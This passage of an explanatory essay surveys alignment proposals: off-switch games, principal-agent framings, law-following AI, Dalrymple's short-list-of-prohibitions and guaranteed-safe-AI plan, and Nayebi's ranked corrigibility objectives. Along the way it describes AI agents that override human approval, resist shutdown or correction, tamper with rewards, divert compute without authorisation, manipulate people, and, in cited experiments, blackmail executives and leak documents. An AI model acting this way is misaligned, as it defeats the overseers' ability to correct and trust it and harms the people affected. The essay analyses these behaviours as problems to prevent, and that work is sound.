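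Benavoli and colleagues point out that such comparisons reveal the order of someone's preferences but not their strength. The agent may learn that the manager prefers the present ward to a bad clinic without learning whether the bad clinic is worth −20 or −5. If it is worth −5, acting at once would be worth +4 instead of −2.

A manager who always reasons correctly may still lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, but the assistant knows only which of the two its code suits. Old-style code scores 3 on the old system and −1 on the new. New-style code scores 5 on the new system and −5 on the old, which it crashes. The four combinations of code and system are equally likely.

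If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code. The assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person for that person's own benefit. Giving the person more information does not reliably prevent this, since Garber and colleagues found cases where it makes the assistant defer less.

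*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket is failing and that its planned grasp will topple the stack. The grasp is worth −840 to the operator if the shelf is faulty and +430 if it is sound. She cannot see the bracket and puts the chance of a fault at 30%, so she would value the grasp at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and approve it. Asking her carries a penalty of 100. The robot predicts that asking would change nothing, so it goes ahead and the stack falls.

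The accident would not happen if the robot and the operator both understood a request for approval as a warning, because the operator would then stop the grasp. The accident also depends on the robot being able only to proceed or ask. A robot that could decline the task might avoid it too.

An agent's wrong belief about how often a human errs can be as harmful as real human error. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that an agent with a mistaken view of human rationality can resist correction even inside this framework. Suppose the manager never errs, but the agent believes she is wrong half the time. If it is 90% sure of its plan, it values deferring at 3.5 and acting at 7, so it overrides her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' original paper also raised the possibility that an agent with another way to learn what she wants could disable the switch, find out and decide for itself. Such gaps are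 one reason to treat corrigibility, a system's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down, as a separate target.

### How assumptions about people bring values back

Someone has to decide what counts as an error before the manager can be given an error rate e. If she stops a plan that would have shortened every queue, she may have misunderstood it, or she may care about something the agent has overlooked. Mindermann and Armstrong's result implies that the agent cannot tell which from her behaviour alone. An agent that expects many errors from nurses and few from executives is therefore relying on a view about whose judgement deserves respect.

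Designers must choose some model of how people decide. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how to relax the assumption that the human is rational, but anyone who relaxes it must put another in its place. *AssistanceZero* compares several human models to find which produces the best assistants. Benavoli and colleagues add that the approach takes a utilitarian perspective, since the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, and say they may find this restriction problematic.

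Advocates can reply that a model of how people make mistakes is a much smaller commitment than a theory of what is good. This seems right, but intent alignment still needs some values, even if it needs fewer than full specification does.

Assistance games also assume that θ never changes, so the agent in the model cannot alter what the manager wants. A real agent might change the manager's wants without meaning harm. Critics of Christiano's definition worried that a system sincerely trying to help could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. His definition counts this as a failure of competence rather than of alignment, which they thought made it sound less important than it is.

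### Whose agent is it?

Economists call it a *principal-agent problem* when someone delegates a task to a person who may not act in their interest. An employee usually knows things the employer does not and has their own goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the difference in knowledge when they designed assistance games, but dropped the conflicting goals. They reasoned that a machine has only the goals its builders give it, so misalignment arises because the builders cannot write down the right reward function.

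*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that models of delegation should allow for agents whose goals differ from the principal's, because adjusting the rewards used in training has not stopped AI agents from developing goals of self-preservation. If so, an assistance game describes the agent that developers hope to build, and its theorems give no assurance about an agent that developed some other goal in training.

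*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) uses the principal-agent account to identify three sources of misalignment. The system's formal objective may differ from what the principal wants, the principal may be unable to see or check what the system does, and there may be several principals with conflicting interests.

Predictive policing shows how these problems combine. A city wants less crime, but a system cannot observe future crime, so it learns from arrest records. Districts that police patrolled heavily in the past have more arrests, so the system sends more patrols there. Residents of those districts have the least power to correct the system.

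LaCroix distinguishes a system's *shareholders*, who here include its developers, users and regulators, from its *stakeholders*, the people it affects. A system can serve its shareholders well and harm its stakeholders, so LaCroix thinks people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what downsides. The hospital's agent could answer to the hospital's managers, doctors or patients. Choosing among them is a moral and political decision, and "do what the principal wants" gives no guidance until somebody makes it.

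An agent with two principals also has to handle disagreement between them. Suppose two managers share authority over the ward, and the day clinic is worth +10 to one and −20 to the other. Both know exactly what they want, so deferring to them does not settle whether to go ahead. The agent would stop if it averaged their values or needed both to agree, but it would go ahead if the manager who likes the plan had sole authority over the ward. The agent therefore needs a rule for combining the managers' preferences into one decision. The original CIRL paper left the case of several humans with competing objectives to future work.

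One reply is to make the hospital the principal and let its board settle disputes as it does now. That works where a legitimate procedure already exists. It helps less with a system that serves the whole world because, as LaCroix argues, any values that everyone shares are too abstract to guide a machine's actions. Developers could instead give each user a separate agent that answers only to them, but the conflicts would then reappear when one person's agent harms someone else.

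### Misuse, third parties and the law

An intent-aligned agent will help a malicious principal as faithfully as a kind one. *Law-Following AI* calls such an agent an "AI henchman". The henchman obeys the law only when doing so serves its principal, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped.

The article illustrates the danger with a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Under American law the prisoner can sue a human warden. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person and the state may be immune. Human officials can also refuse unlawful orders, which makes tyranny harder. Replacing them with AI henchmen would remove that protection.

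Harm to third parties does not require malice. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) observes that discussions of alignment mostly concern whether software does what its user wants, while the law of agency also covers how agents affect other people. The hospital's agent might shorten its queue by sending difficult patients to a neighbouring hospital. If the plan is worth +10 to the manager and −50 to the neighbours, a perfectly rational manager who doesn't care about the neighbours will approve it. In the off-switch game, their loss matters only to the extent that she cares about it.

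Intent alignment would still prevent some harm to outsiders. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms whose AI agents divert computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorised task. The more the agents divert, the more likely it is that a loss will affect all the firms. This loss reduces the firms' income more than it reduces the agents' scores on their proxy objective, which gives the agents another reason to divert. Agents that did what their owners wanted would not start this cycle.

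Advocates usually respond to the remaining cases by saying that misuse is a problem for the law, which already punishes people who use tools to hurt others. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) states that "the principal's authority never supersedes the law". It adds that alignment training often makes a model refuse a malicious user. However, such a refusal goes beyond intent alignment, because it comes from a value the developers put in the model.

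*Law-Following AI* supports holding principals liable but argues that liability is not enough when the stakes are high. An agent's lawbreaking may be hard to detect and its effects hard to prove, and the principal may be unable to pay or immune from suit. The article therefore proposes AI agents that are loyal to their principals but refuse to break important laws for them. Human agents likewise have no duty to follow unlawful instructions. The article considers law a more legitimate constraint than the developers' own ethics because elected legislatures make it and courts settle disputes about it.

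Critics doubt that making AI systems follow the law would be any easier. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) cites experiments by Anthropic in which models with harmless business goals blackmailed executives and leaked confidential documents. A model that behaves this way might also break the law, or obey it only while it believes someone is watching. This is a good reason to doubt that law will solve the technical problem, but it does not affect the argument about legitimacy. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that laws made for humans may not work for much more capable agents, and that such agents may help shape the law. For example, an agent working for a rich debtor could campaign for weaker protection of creditors without breaking any rule.

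Adding the law also changes the original proposal, because an agent that refuses to commit murder whatever its principal wants has a value specification, one that a legislature wrote and can amend. *Law-Following AI* would have agents read the law in ordinary language, which is roughly Level 2 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, so what the specification forbids would depend on the agent's own interpretation.

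## The case for specifying only the prevention of catastrophic harm

David Dalrymple, a lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, conjectures that a short list of prohibitions would be enough to make it very likely that humanity survives the arrival of powerful AI. A criminal code contains thousands of prohibitions, but most of them have little to do with human survival. The short list would not make the future good, but people could work out the rest of their values afterwards.

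### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, stated the conjecture in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) and called it the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*. ("Deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions.) It uses a mathematical model of the world, in which a *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions over a finite stretch of time. A *feature* assigns a number to each trajectory. According to the hypothesis, there is a set of features with these properties:

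- People can understand them.
- Each feature takes values in (−∞, 0], so a trajectory can score 0 or less but never more.
- If all the features are near 0, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable. Existential safety means roughly that AI does not wipe out humanity.
- Keeping all of them at 0 is feasible, with high probability, using technology within the reach of science.

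For the hospital's agent, one feature might be minus the number of patients it poisons. A year with no poisonings scores 0 and a year with three scores −3.

Dalrymple is looking for a property, Q, that requires much less than full human values but more than bare survival. A world that follows every principle that humanity's coherent extrapolated volition would endorse also satisfies Q, and in any world that satisfies Q, AI does not kill everyone. He expects Q to include some minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living.

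Specifying only the prevention of catastrophic harm gives the builders less to formalise and less to agree on. Dalrymple believes that success at this stage "does not require loading very much of human values". *Safety First*, a short defence of the idea, argues that preventing actively harmful outcomes may be a separate problem from producing good ones, and hopefully an easier one.

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) reports Dalrymple's analogy that a person who knows nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. This limit also rules out some louder music that would have done no damage, but that is acceptable because a safety limit only has to be sufficient for safety.

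### Why the features stop at zero

With an uncapped score, the hospital's agent would accept one death to save 1,001 weeks of waiting. Its designers could replace that score with two capped features. One would subtract a point for every week a patient waits beyond the eighteenth, and the other would subtract 1,000 for every death. Once nobody waits more than eighteen weeks, shortening waits further adds nothing to the score, so it can't offset a death. As with any bounded specification, the agent can also stop once it scores 0 on both features.

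The cap gives less protection when the features cannot all be at 0. If patients are already waiting a total of 2,000 weeks too long, an agent that adds the two features together would again accept a death to remove 1,001 of those weeks. The hypothesis therefore depends on its claim that all the features can be at 0 at the same time.

Dalrymple has also suggested scoring the world by its worst-treated citizen instead of by a sum, so that benefits to some people cannot offset an injury to another. But if one citizen has suffered a terrible injury that the agent cannot undo, lesser injuries to everyone else do not change the score.

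Even a capped score can reward an agent for seeking power. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), Dalrymple points out that an agent can nearly always make a desired outcome a little more probable by gaining more control. He would therefore cap the probability too, at 98% for example, so that the agent gains nothing by raising it further. He would score whole trajectories, including the agent's actions, because a score based only on the final state could permit any means of reaching it. He would also penalise the agent for moving the world away from the course it would have taken without powerful AI.

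An agent could avoid this last penalty by controlling people to keep the world on its expected course. To prevent this, Dalrymple proposes leaving human behaviour largely open in the world model, without assigning odds to what people will do. He argues that if the agent has to allow for almost anything people might do, its most effective way to limit the worst-case departure from the expected course is to leave them alone.

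### Boundaries as a definition of harm

To specify these features, Dalrymple proposes to define most of the prohibited harms as violations of boundaries, above all the boundaries of persons. He is optimistic largely because of work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant, who have tried to describe boundaries mathematically. He hopes that a boundary is a *natural abstraction*, a concept that very different minds would arrive at because it marks a real division in the world.

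The mathematical tool is the *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from its environment. If I is the state of the inside, E the state of the environment and B the state of the blanket, then

P(I, E | B) = P(I | B) · P(E | B)

An observer who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside from further facts about the environment. A person's skin and sense organs act roughly as such a blanket. The ward affects a patient through what the patient sees, hears, touches and swallows. A bullet or a virus breaks through this separation, and the proposal counts that as a violation.

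The definition refers to cause and information but not to what anyone enjoys or admires, so people with very different moral views could in principle accept it. It also leaves a great deal out. Dalrymple says a system built on it could make sure people don't die of violence or pandemics, but probably not of cancer. His reason, as Kolly and Segerie quote it, is that "cancer takes place inside the Markov Blanket", so intervening would conflict with preserving the boundary.

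| Event at the hospital | Does it cross a person's boundary? |
|---|---|
| An infection spreads from one patient to the rest of the ward | Yes |
| A visitor attacks a nurse | Yes |
| A surgeon removes a tumour with the patient's consent | Yes, physically, so the rule needs an exception |
| A patient dies of cancer while waiting for treatment | No |
| The agent tells a nurse about a deadline that does not exist | Not physically, since the words arrive through the ears |

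A hospital agent that followed only the boundary rule could let its whole waiting list die of untreated disease. Dalrymple accepts this major limitation because he offers the rule only as a stopgap against extinction. One reader supported the proposal by observing that a manual on how not to kill the orangutans in a zoo would run to a few hundred pages at most. The comparison also illustrates what the rule leaves out, since few people would be content with the life of a well-kept zoo animal.

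The surgeon's case is harder to set aside because the rule forbids something good. Dalrymple himself points out that without some way for people to consent to a boundary crossing, an overzealous protector would prevent surgery. Critch has an idea for "boundary protocols" that would handle consent, but Dalrymple said he did not see how to fill in the mathematics. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as valid consent from a child or a patient in great pain.

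It also matters whether the agent must only avoid crossing boundaries itself or must also stop others from crossing them. Protecting people from violence and pandemics requires the stronger duty, because the harm comes from attackers and viruses rather than from the agent. The 2022 proposal would start closer to the weaker duty, with a score that counts only the effects of the agent's own actions while it builds planetary-scale infrastructure.

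An agent with the stronger duty might prevent most infections by locking everyone indoors. Dalrymple thinks a protector should also defend the boundaries of aggressors, which would limit such measures. But sometimes only force will stop an attacker. A critic cited killing Hitler in 1940, which would have crossed one person's boundary and might have saved millions. A supporter of the boundary approach wondered whether the rule should then minimise the total number of violations, but worried that this came close to utilitarianism. Such a rule would again weigh one person's injury against another's, which the prohibitions were meant to avoid.

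Dalrymple calls his ideal protector a "night watchman", a phrase he traces to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick defended a minimal state that protects its citizens against force, theft and fraud. Many people reject such a state because it does not help the sick and poor. Dalrymple's version adds a guaranteed share of natural resources. He also imagines that, with a night watchman in place, everyone could have their own AI, and these AIs could work on cancer.

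### The guaranteed-safety architecture

A list of prohibitions does nothing until something enforces it. In the guaranteed-safety architecture, the list becomes the specification, and a verifier checks proposed policies against it using the world model. Dalrymple's 2022 post gives the two other components hypotheses of their own. The world model has to be accurate enough to rely on and simple enough for a group of people to understand, and the checking has to become feasible for very capable systems. In outline, the process runs as follows:

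1. AI systems help people write the world model, which combines scientific theories at many scales, and people review each part.
2. People state their prohibitions in the language of the model. AI assistants search for trajectories that satisfy the whole list but that people would hate, and people then amend the list.
3. A powerful AI system that nobody has to trust searches for a policy and for a proof that the policy meets the specification.
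4. A much simpler program checks the proof. Bad guesses by the AI system can slow the search, but they cannot make a false proof pass.
5. The policy runs for a limited time. Its score ignores everything after the deadline, so it has no reason to keep itself running.

Dalrymple and colleagues turn this into a definition with three requirements. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee, and the world model must cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification. The specification must encode societal risk criteria, "which should ideally be determined by collective deliberation".

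A risk criterion of this kind can be a curve that sets how often society will tolerate accidents of each size. For the hospital, it might allow an error that kills one patient once in ten years and an error that kills a hundred once in a million years. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that writing these figures down makes democratic oversight easier, because regulators and the public can read the developer's assumptions and challenge them. Rival countries could also check a proof without trusting one another, much as inspections have helped make nuclear treaties possible.

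Their definition does not settle who should deliberate or how. Kolly and Segerie call this a "political bargain in place of outer alignment" (outer alignment means giving the system the right objective) and regard it as one of the plan's main weaknesses. Somebody would have to decide whether the parties are countries, religions, companies or generations, and how much weight to give each one.

Dalrymple's 2023 list proposes a bargaining procedure limited to changes that leave nobody worse off, by their own standards, than they would be without superintelligence. A commenter replied with a hypothetical in which two people, Gregg and Jeff, both find it intolerable for an AI to let heretics live well. They disagree about who the heretics are, and everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. Anything that improves anyone's life makes the world worse by Gregg's standards or by Jeff's, so no permitted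 change benefits anyone. Most real people may be less stubborn, but a procedure that gives everyone a veto has to allow for the few who are as stubborn as Gregg and Jeff.

The guarantee also depends on the world model. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the verifier has proved a policy safe for n steps. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, people should believe that the policy will be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is a day and ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is 99.9% for a week, 96% for a year and 69% for a decade.

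This arithmetic favours short runs, and Dalrymple's statements about duration vary. The 2022 post suggests that the founders might set the limit at some number of decades. In 2023, Kolly and Segerie reported that he was optimistic about finding prohibitions that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until a better solution was found. They warned that relying on such prohibitions for decades could be risky.

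People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person with a set of possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities to them, and requiring the policy to be safe for every behaviour in the set. A wider set makes the guarantee more trustworthy but harder to obtain. If the hospital's model allows for nurses who ignore every instruction, perhaps no policy for running the wards will meet this requirement.

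### The Safeguarded AI programme

The British government funded an attempt to build much of this. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, hired Dalrymple to direct its Safeguarded AI programme, with a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. According to its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid, under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to help build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

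ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. It cancelled that part of the programme in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each of the latest general-purpose models had been more capable than he expected. He thought such models would soon have many of the abilities the programme had planned to pay for, and that he would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. He said the team believed in the programme's vision as much as before.

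Dalrymple later handed the programme to Nora Ammann, as ARIA (2026) announced in April, and the new thesis followed in May. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), confirms that the £18 million went to tooling, software that lets many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs while people audit them. She adds that another reason for the change was that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

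The change of course is weak evidence about the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. ARIA's reasons were the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, and neither is relevant to whether a short list of prohibitions would keep people alive. A verified firewall would not test the hypothesis either, because its specification concerns which data may pass. A successful proof would support the claim that verification can work on important software, but it would provide little evidence about which prohibitions protect humanity.

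The new thesis is more informative about the requirement for collective deliberation. In it, Ammann lists as an open problem how to make well-informed choices about acceptable risk that the people affected see as legitimate. The programme aims to find ways for diverse groups to deliberate about risks and to combine their preferences through a formal bargaining method. Dalrymple and colleagues had made societal risk criteria part of their definition two years earlier, but the programme most closely associated with that definition was still working out how to set them.

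Small demonstrations of the original plan have also been slow to appear. Kolly and Segerie listed a toy version of Super Mario, with a world model of the kind Dalrymple proposes, as an early project. A reviewer commenting later on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* regretted that nobody seemed to have published one after two years, and called the lack of prototypes the main reason not to recommend such designs to policymakers.

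In 2023, Dalrymple gave the whole plan only about a 30% chance of working in time. He has since become more hopeful about ordinary language models. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, he argues that language models came to understand what it means to be good somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Vals reports in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* that Dalrymple now thinks it unlikely that scaled-up versions of these models would kill everyone. If Dalrymple is right, a stopgap is less urgent, but the hypothesis could still be true.

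### Whether a finite list can secure survival

A critic of the boundary proposal argued that no finite set of rules would ensure humanity's survival, since good conduct depends on too many things for rules to capture. In the critic's example, AI systems take over the entire economy and wait until people have lost the ability to run it. The systems then stop maintaining the machines, and everyone dies even though the systems never touched anybody.

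A defender replied that if the AI had promised to support people, withdrawing that support would be a kind of theft and so would violate a boundary. This reply works only if the AI made such a promise, and it extends the idea of a boundary well beyond a person's skin.

A better reply is that the list can include features other than boundaries. Dalrymple also wants a minimum standard of living, and a feature that measured it would fall far below 0 when the machines stopped. The critic's example shows that boundaries alone are not enough, but the hypothesis is that *some* understandable list is enough, so one bad list cannot refute it. The hypothesis remains a conjecture until somebody produces a list that survives scrutiny, and Dalrymple's posts offer only parts of one.

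Short time limits make the critic's example harder to deal with. Suppose each policy runs for a week and leaves people slightly less able to grow food or run a power station without AI. Nobody lacks food or power in any week, so every policy passes its check, even as people come to depend on AI completely. A feature that measured how well people could manage without AI would reveal the trend, but someone would have to think of including it.

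This also casts doubt on one of Dalrymple's main reassurances, his 2022 claim that if any of his hypotheses failed, the failure would show up before deployment and the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. That is plausible for the verifier, because a policy without a proof is never deployed. It is less plausible for the list of prohibitions. If the list omits a fatal harm, a policy that causes that harm can still have a valid proof and be deployed. The only safeguard is the search for trajectories that satisfy the list but horrify people, and that search may miss some.

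Harmful persuasion is especially difficult to add to a list of prohibited catastrophes. A commenter on Dalrymple's 2023 list worried about AI-generated arguments and propaganda making everyone "effectively insane". To forbid this, a specification has to distinguish misleading people from informing them. The commenter suspected that nobody could draw that line without first specifying human values or solving deep problems in philosophy. If so, even a specification limited to preventing catastrophes would need the fuller account of human values.

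Dalrymple answered that his system would accept only a proof that a policy meets the specification, never a moral argument from a superintelligence. People would settle the moral questions beforehand, with the help of AI no smarter than they are. He said the penalty for changing the course of the world, together with a model that leaves human behaviour open, would steer the search for policies away from propaganda. The commenter was not satisfied, because everything a powerful system does indirectly affects people. The penalty therefore needs a definition of "change" that permits useful work and excludes manipulation, and Dalrymple had not supplied one.

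Another commenter asked how long the prohibition on catastrophe should last. If it lasts forever, designers must decide whether a future in which machines take the world apart and run detailed simulations of its inhabitants is a catastrophe or a triumph. That depends on the moral value of those simulations, which is the kind of question the short list was supposed to avoid. If the prohibition is temporary, a hostile AI can wait for it to end.

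The commenter suggested a solution, which Dalrymple confirmed he had in mind. The protective system would operate for a limited time and stop any other powerful AI from acting unless human experts had approved it, perhaps by signing it with a cryptographic key. The specification can then leave the value of simulated lives undecided, but it has to define who can approve an AI.

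## The case for specifying only human control

Some researchers would limit the specification almost entirely to rules about who can stop an AI system or approve its plans. If people can always correct the system, nobody has to write down the rest of human values in advance.

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, defends this position mathematically in two papers for the artificial intelligence conference AAAI 2026. The first argues that aligning AI with all human values would take too much communication. The second proposes five objectives to keep a system under human control without aligning it with all human values.

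Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches a similar position by a different argument. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he says an AI should simply defer to its operators, because any preferences it has about the world, even ones people share, will become distorted as it improves itself and could lead it to attempt a takeover.

### Alignment as reaching agreement

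The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if rational people start from the same beliefs and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must match, even if each person has seen different evidence. In 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked out how many messages they need to exchange to roughly agree. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) extends this work to many agents with many objectives and different starting beliefs.

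The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective is a function f that gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. There are D states, and the agents have different information about which one they are in. They exchange messages about the scores they expect and update their beliefs. They agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

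Suppose one objective is the safety of a hospital ward tonight. The hospital's AI agent expects a score of 0.9 because the rota is full, but a nurse who knows that two colleagues are ill expects 0.6. If ε is 0.05, they have to keep exchanging messages until their estimates are within 0.05 of each other.

Nayebi assumes that the agents are perfectly rational, cooperative and able to compute anything. He reasons that if agreement is expensive even for them, it will be at least as expensive for real people and machines. His general lower bound on the number of bits they must exchange is

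Ω(M · N² · log(1/ε))

The Ω means "at least some constant times this". For some objectives and starting beliefs, no method of communication can do better.

### How the cost grows

Going from 5 objectives to 500 multiplies the bound by 100 if the number of agents is fixed, and going from 10 agents to 1,000 multiplies it by 10,000 if the number of objectives is fixed. Greater precision raises the bound much less, since tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.001 only triples it.

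A 2025 version of *Intrinsic Barriers* proves the bound with an example in which each agent privately holds a random number and the objective is the sum of all the numbers, scaled down. If one agent sends another t bits about its number, the chance that they agree is at most 2ε · 2ᵗ. To agree with probability at least 1 − δ, they therefore need at least log₂((1 − δ)/2ε) bits, which is between 5 and 6 when ε is 0.01 and δ is small. The proof then multiplies this minimum by the number of pairs of agents and the number of objectives.

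Multiplying by the number of pairs is a mistake, because one message can serve many pairs. Suppose one of 1,000 agents collects the others' numbers, adds them all up and sends everyone the total. This takes 1,998 messages of fewer than 20 bits each, or under 40,000 bits. Adding up the 499,500 pairs separately gives a supposed minimum of about 2.8 million bits. In this example the number of bits grows only a little faster than N, so the factor of 10,000 for extra agents needs a different proof.

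The dependence on M, the number of values, is more secure and matters more to Nayebi's case. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* (2025), his online summary of the two papers, he calls M the more fundamental bottleneck. He points out that AI systems mostly need to agree with people, not with one another, which already reduces N² to N.

### Whether encoding all human values is intractable

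Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable", and he names Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as a proposal that faces this barrier. But encoding is not intractable for any ordinary number of values when the number of bits required grows in proportion to M. With 500 values, 1,000 agents and ε = 0.01, even the N² formula gives about 3.3 billion bits if the constant is 1, which is around 400 megabytes and smaller than many film files.

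The bound becomes prohibitive only if M is astronomically large. Nayebi gives the example of M proportional to D, which he described in a June 2026 talk as "one objective per state". The number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts that can vary. A hospital with 500 beds, each full or empty, already has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible states. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and nobody could communicate a separate objective for each state.

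It is not clear why human values would require so many objectives. Nayebi's summary suggests that a value may break into many pieces because people agree about some situations and disagree about others. But each function f already scores every state, so one objective can treat different situations differently. The objectives in the proof are also unrelated, so agreeing on one doesn't help the agents agree on the next. Human values are more closely related. A system that learns that a manager objects to deceiving patients can make a good guess about deceiving nurses. The bound shows that some possible set of values would require this much communication, but it doesn't show that human values would.

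Nayebi has another lower bound that includes the number of states directly:

Ω(M · N² · [Dν + log(1/ε)])

Here ν is a minimum distance between the agents' starting beliefs. This bound applies to a narrower class of methods, in which each bit shifts the evidence by a limited amount and the agents first establish a common starting point. Nayebi considers the number of states the bigger problem in practice. But that number affects a system with one objective as well as one with 500, so it is a weak reason to prefer a short list of objectives. He proposes concentrating on the states that matter most for safety, and someone writing a fuller specification could do the same.

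His most dramatic figure is also for a single objective. For two agents with limited computing power and very loose tolerances, he calculates far more steps than there are atoms in the universe. This is an upper bound on the time one particular method might take, so a better method could be much faster.

Agreeing on expected scores is also different from agreeing morally. The agents in the model all share the same function f and disagree only about the state of the world. Two managers may know all the same facts and still disagree about whether age should decide who gets the last intensive-care bed. To fit them into the model, we could treat each manager's wishes as a private fact and let f add the wishes up. The managers could then agree on the total while still disagreeing about the bed, and someone would already have chosen to combine their wishes by addition.

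Nayebi notes that f can mark the best action instead of giving a general score, so that the agents agree on what to do, but somebody still has to define "best". The model therefore measures how much information agents must share about an objective that is already defined, and is little help in estimating how hard it is to settle a moral dispute. Moral disputes could make full specification harder than the bound implies, but showing this would require a separate argument.

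### Whether pretraining has already paid the cost

A reader of Nayebi's summary suggested that most of the communication of human values may already happen in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns from an enormous body of text. Even if human values are complex and fragile, they might be almost entirely deducible from that text, in which case developers would only need to give the model a short pointer to them.

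Nayebi replied that a pointer is a compressed index into a large set of possibilities. Building it requires resolving the same ambiguity during pretraining, so the lower bound applies at whatever stage developers supply the bits. The reader accepted this but answered that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. Thirty trillion tokens of text (words or pieces of words) contain about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the model can store.

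The reader's figure of 10¹⁵ bits is about 300,000 times the 3.3 billion bits in the example with 500 values. Most of the text is not about values, and some of what is will be repetitive or wrong, but the margin is large. Developers also train on this text anyway, because the model needs it to learn everything else. Nayebi is right that pretraining does not escape the bound, but for a few hundred values the bound is low enough that pretraining could plausibly meet it. If there were one value for each of 2⁵⁰⁰ states, pretraining would not help, since 10¹⁵ is only about 2⁵⁰.

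### Five objectives in order of priority

Nayebi's alternative starts from a definition of corrigibility that Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues published in 2015. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked. It does not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and it does not press the button itself or cause someone else to. Any new agents it creates must also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it carries out its task.

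Nayebi reviewed earlier attempts to meet this definition in a January 2026 talk. A fixed penalty for resisting shutdown fails if the task's reward is large enough. Making an agent uncertain about human preferences, as in the off-switch game, depends on the human being rational and may give the agent a reason to manipulate the evidence about what people want. Making an agent indifferent to shutdown does not ensure that its successors will obey.

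His second paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), proves that no single unrestricted reward can meet all five requirements in every environment where the agent earns nothing after shutdown, can tamper with its reward to make it permanently higher, and earns a positive reward from some catastrophes. An agent that maximises total reward will avoid shutdown whenever continuing would earn more reward. Nayebi therefore separates safety from the task and gives the agent five objectives, ranked in lexicographic order.

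| Priority | Objective | Score | For the hospital's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for approval; −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | Propose closing a ward, then wait for the manager |
| 2 | Preserving the off switch | Loses up to 1 for changing the chance that the switch works, compared with doing nothing | Do not move to a server the manager cannot reach |
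| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true; −1 otherwise | Do not invent a discharge deadline |
| 4 | Low impact | Loses up to 1 for changing a chosen set of other measures, compared with doing nothing | Do not use up the drug supply to clear one queue |
| 5 | The task | Between −B and B | Cut waiting times |

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five scores, α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. To stop gains on the task from outweighing safety, as saved weeks of waiting could outweigh a death, Nayebi caps the task score at B and requires large gaps between the weights:

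- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/|c|)α₅, where c is in effect the smallest impact penalty that counts

Suppose B is 10 and α₅ is 1. The task can then change the total by at most 20, from −10 to +10. If the smallest impact penalty is 0.1, α₄ must be more than 200 for even this penalty to lower the total by more than 20. A penalty of 0.01 would lower the total by only about 2, and the agent might accept that to improve its task score. Nayebi suggests rounding impacts up to fixed steps, which avoids very small penalties.

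### What the theorems guarantee

Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the best policy under these weights is always to wait for approval, leave the off switch alone, make only true statements and put minimizing impact ahead of the task. The result holds whatever the human and the agent know and however badly the human reasons.

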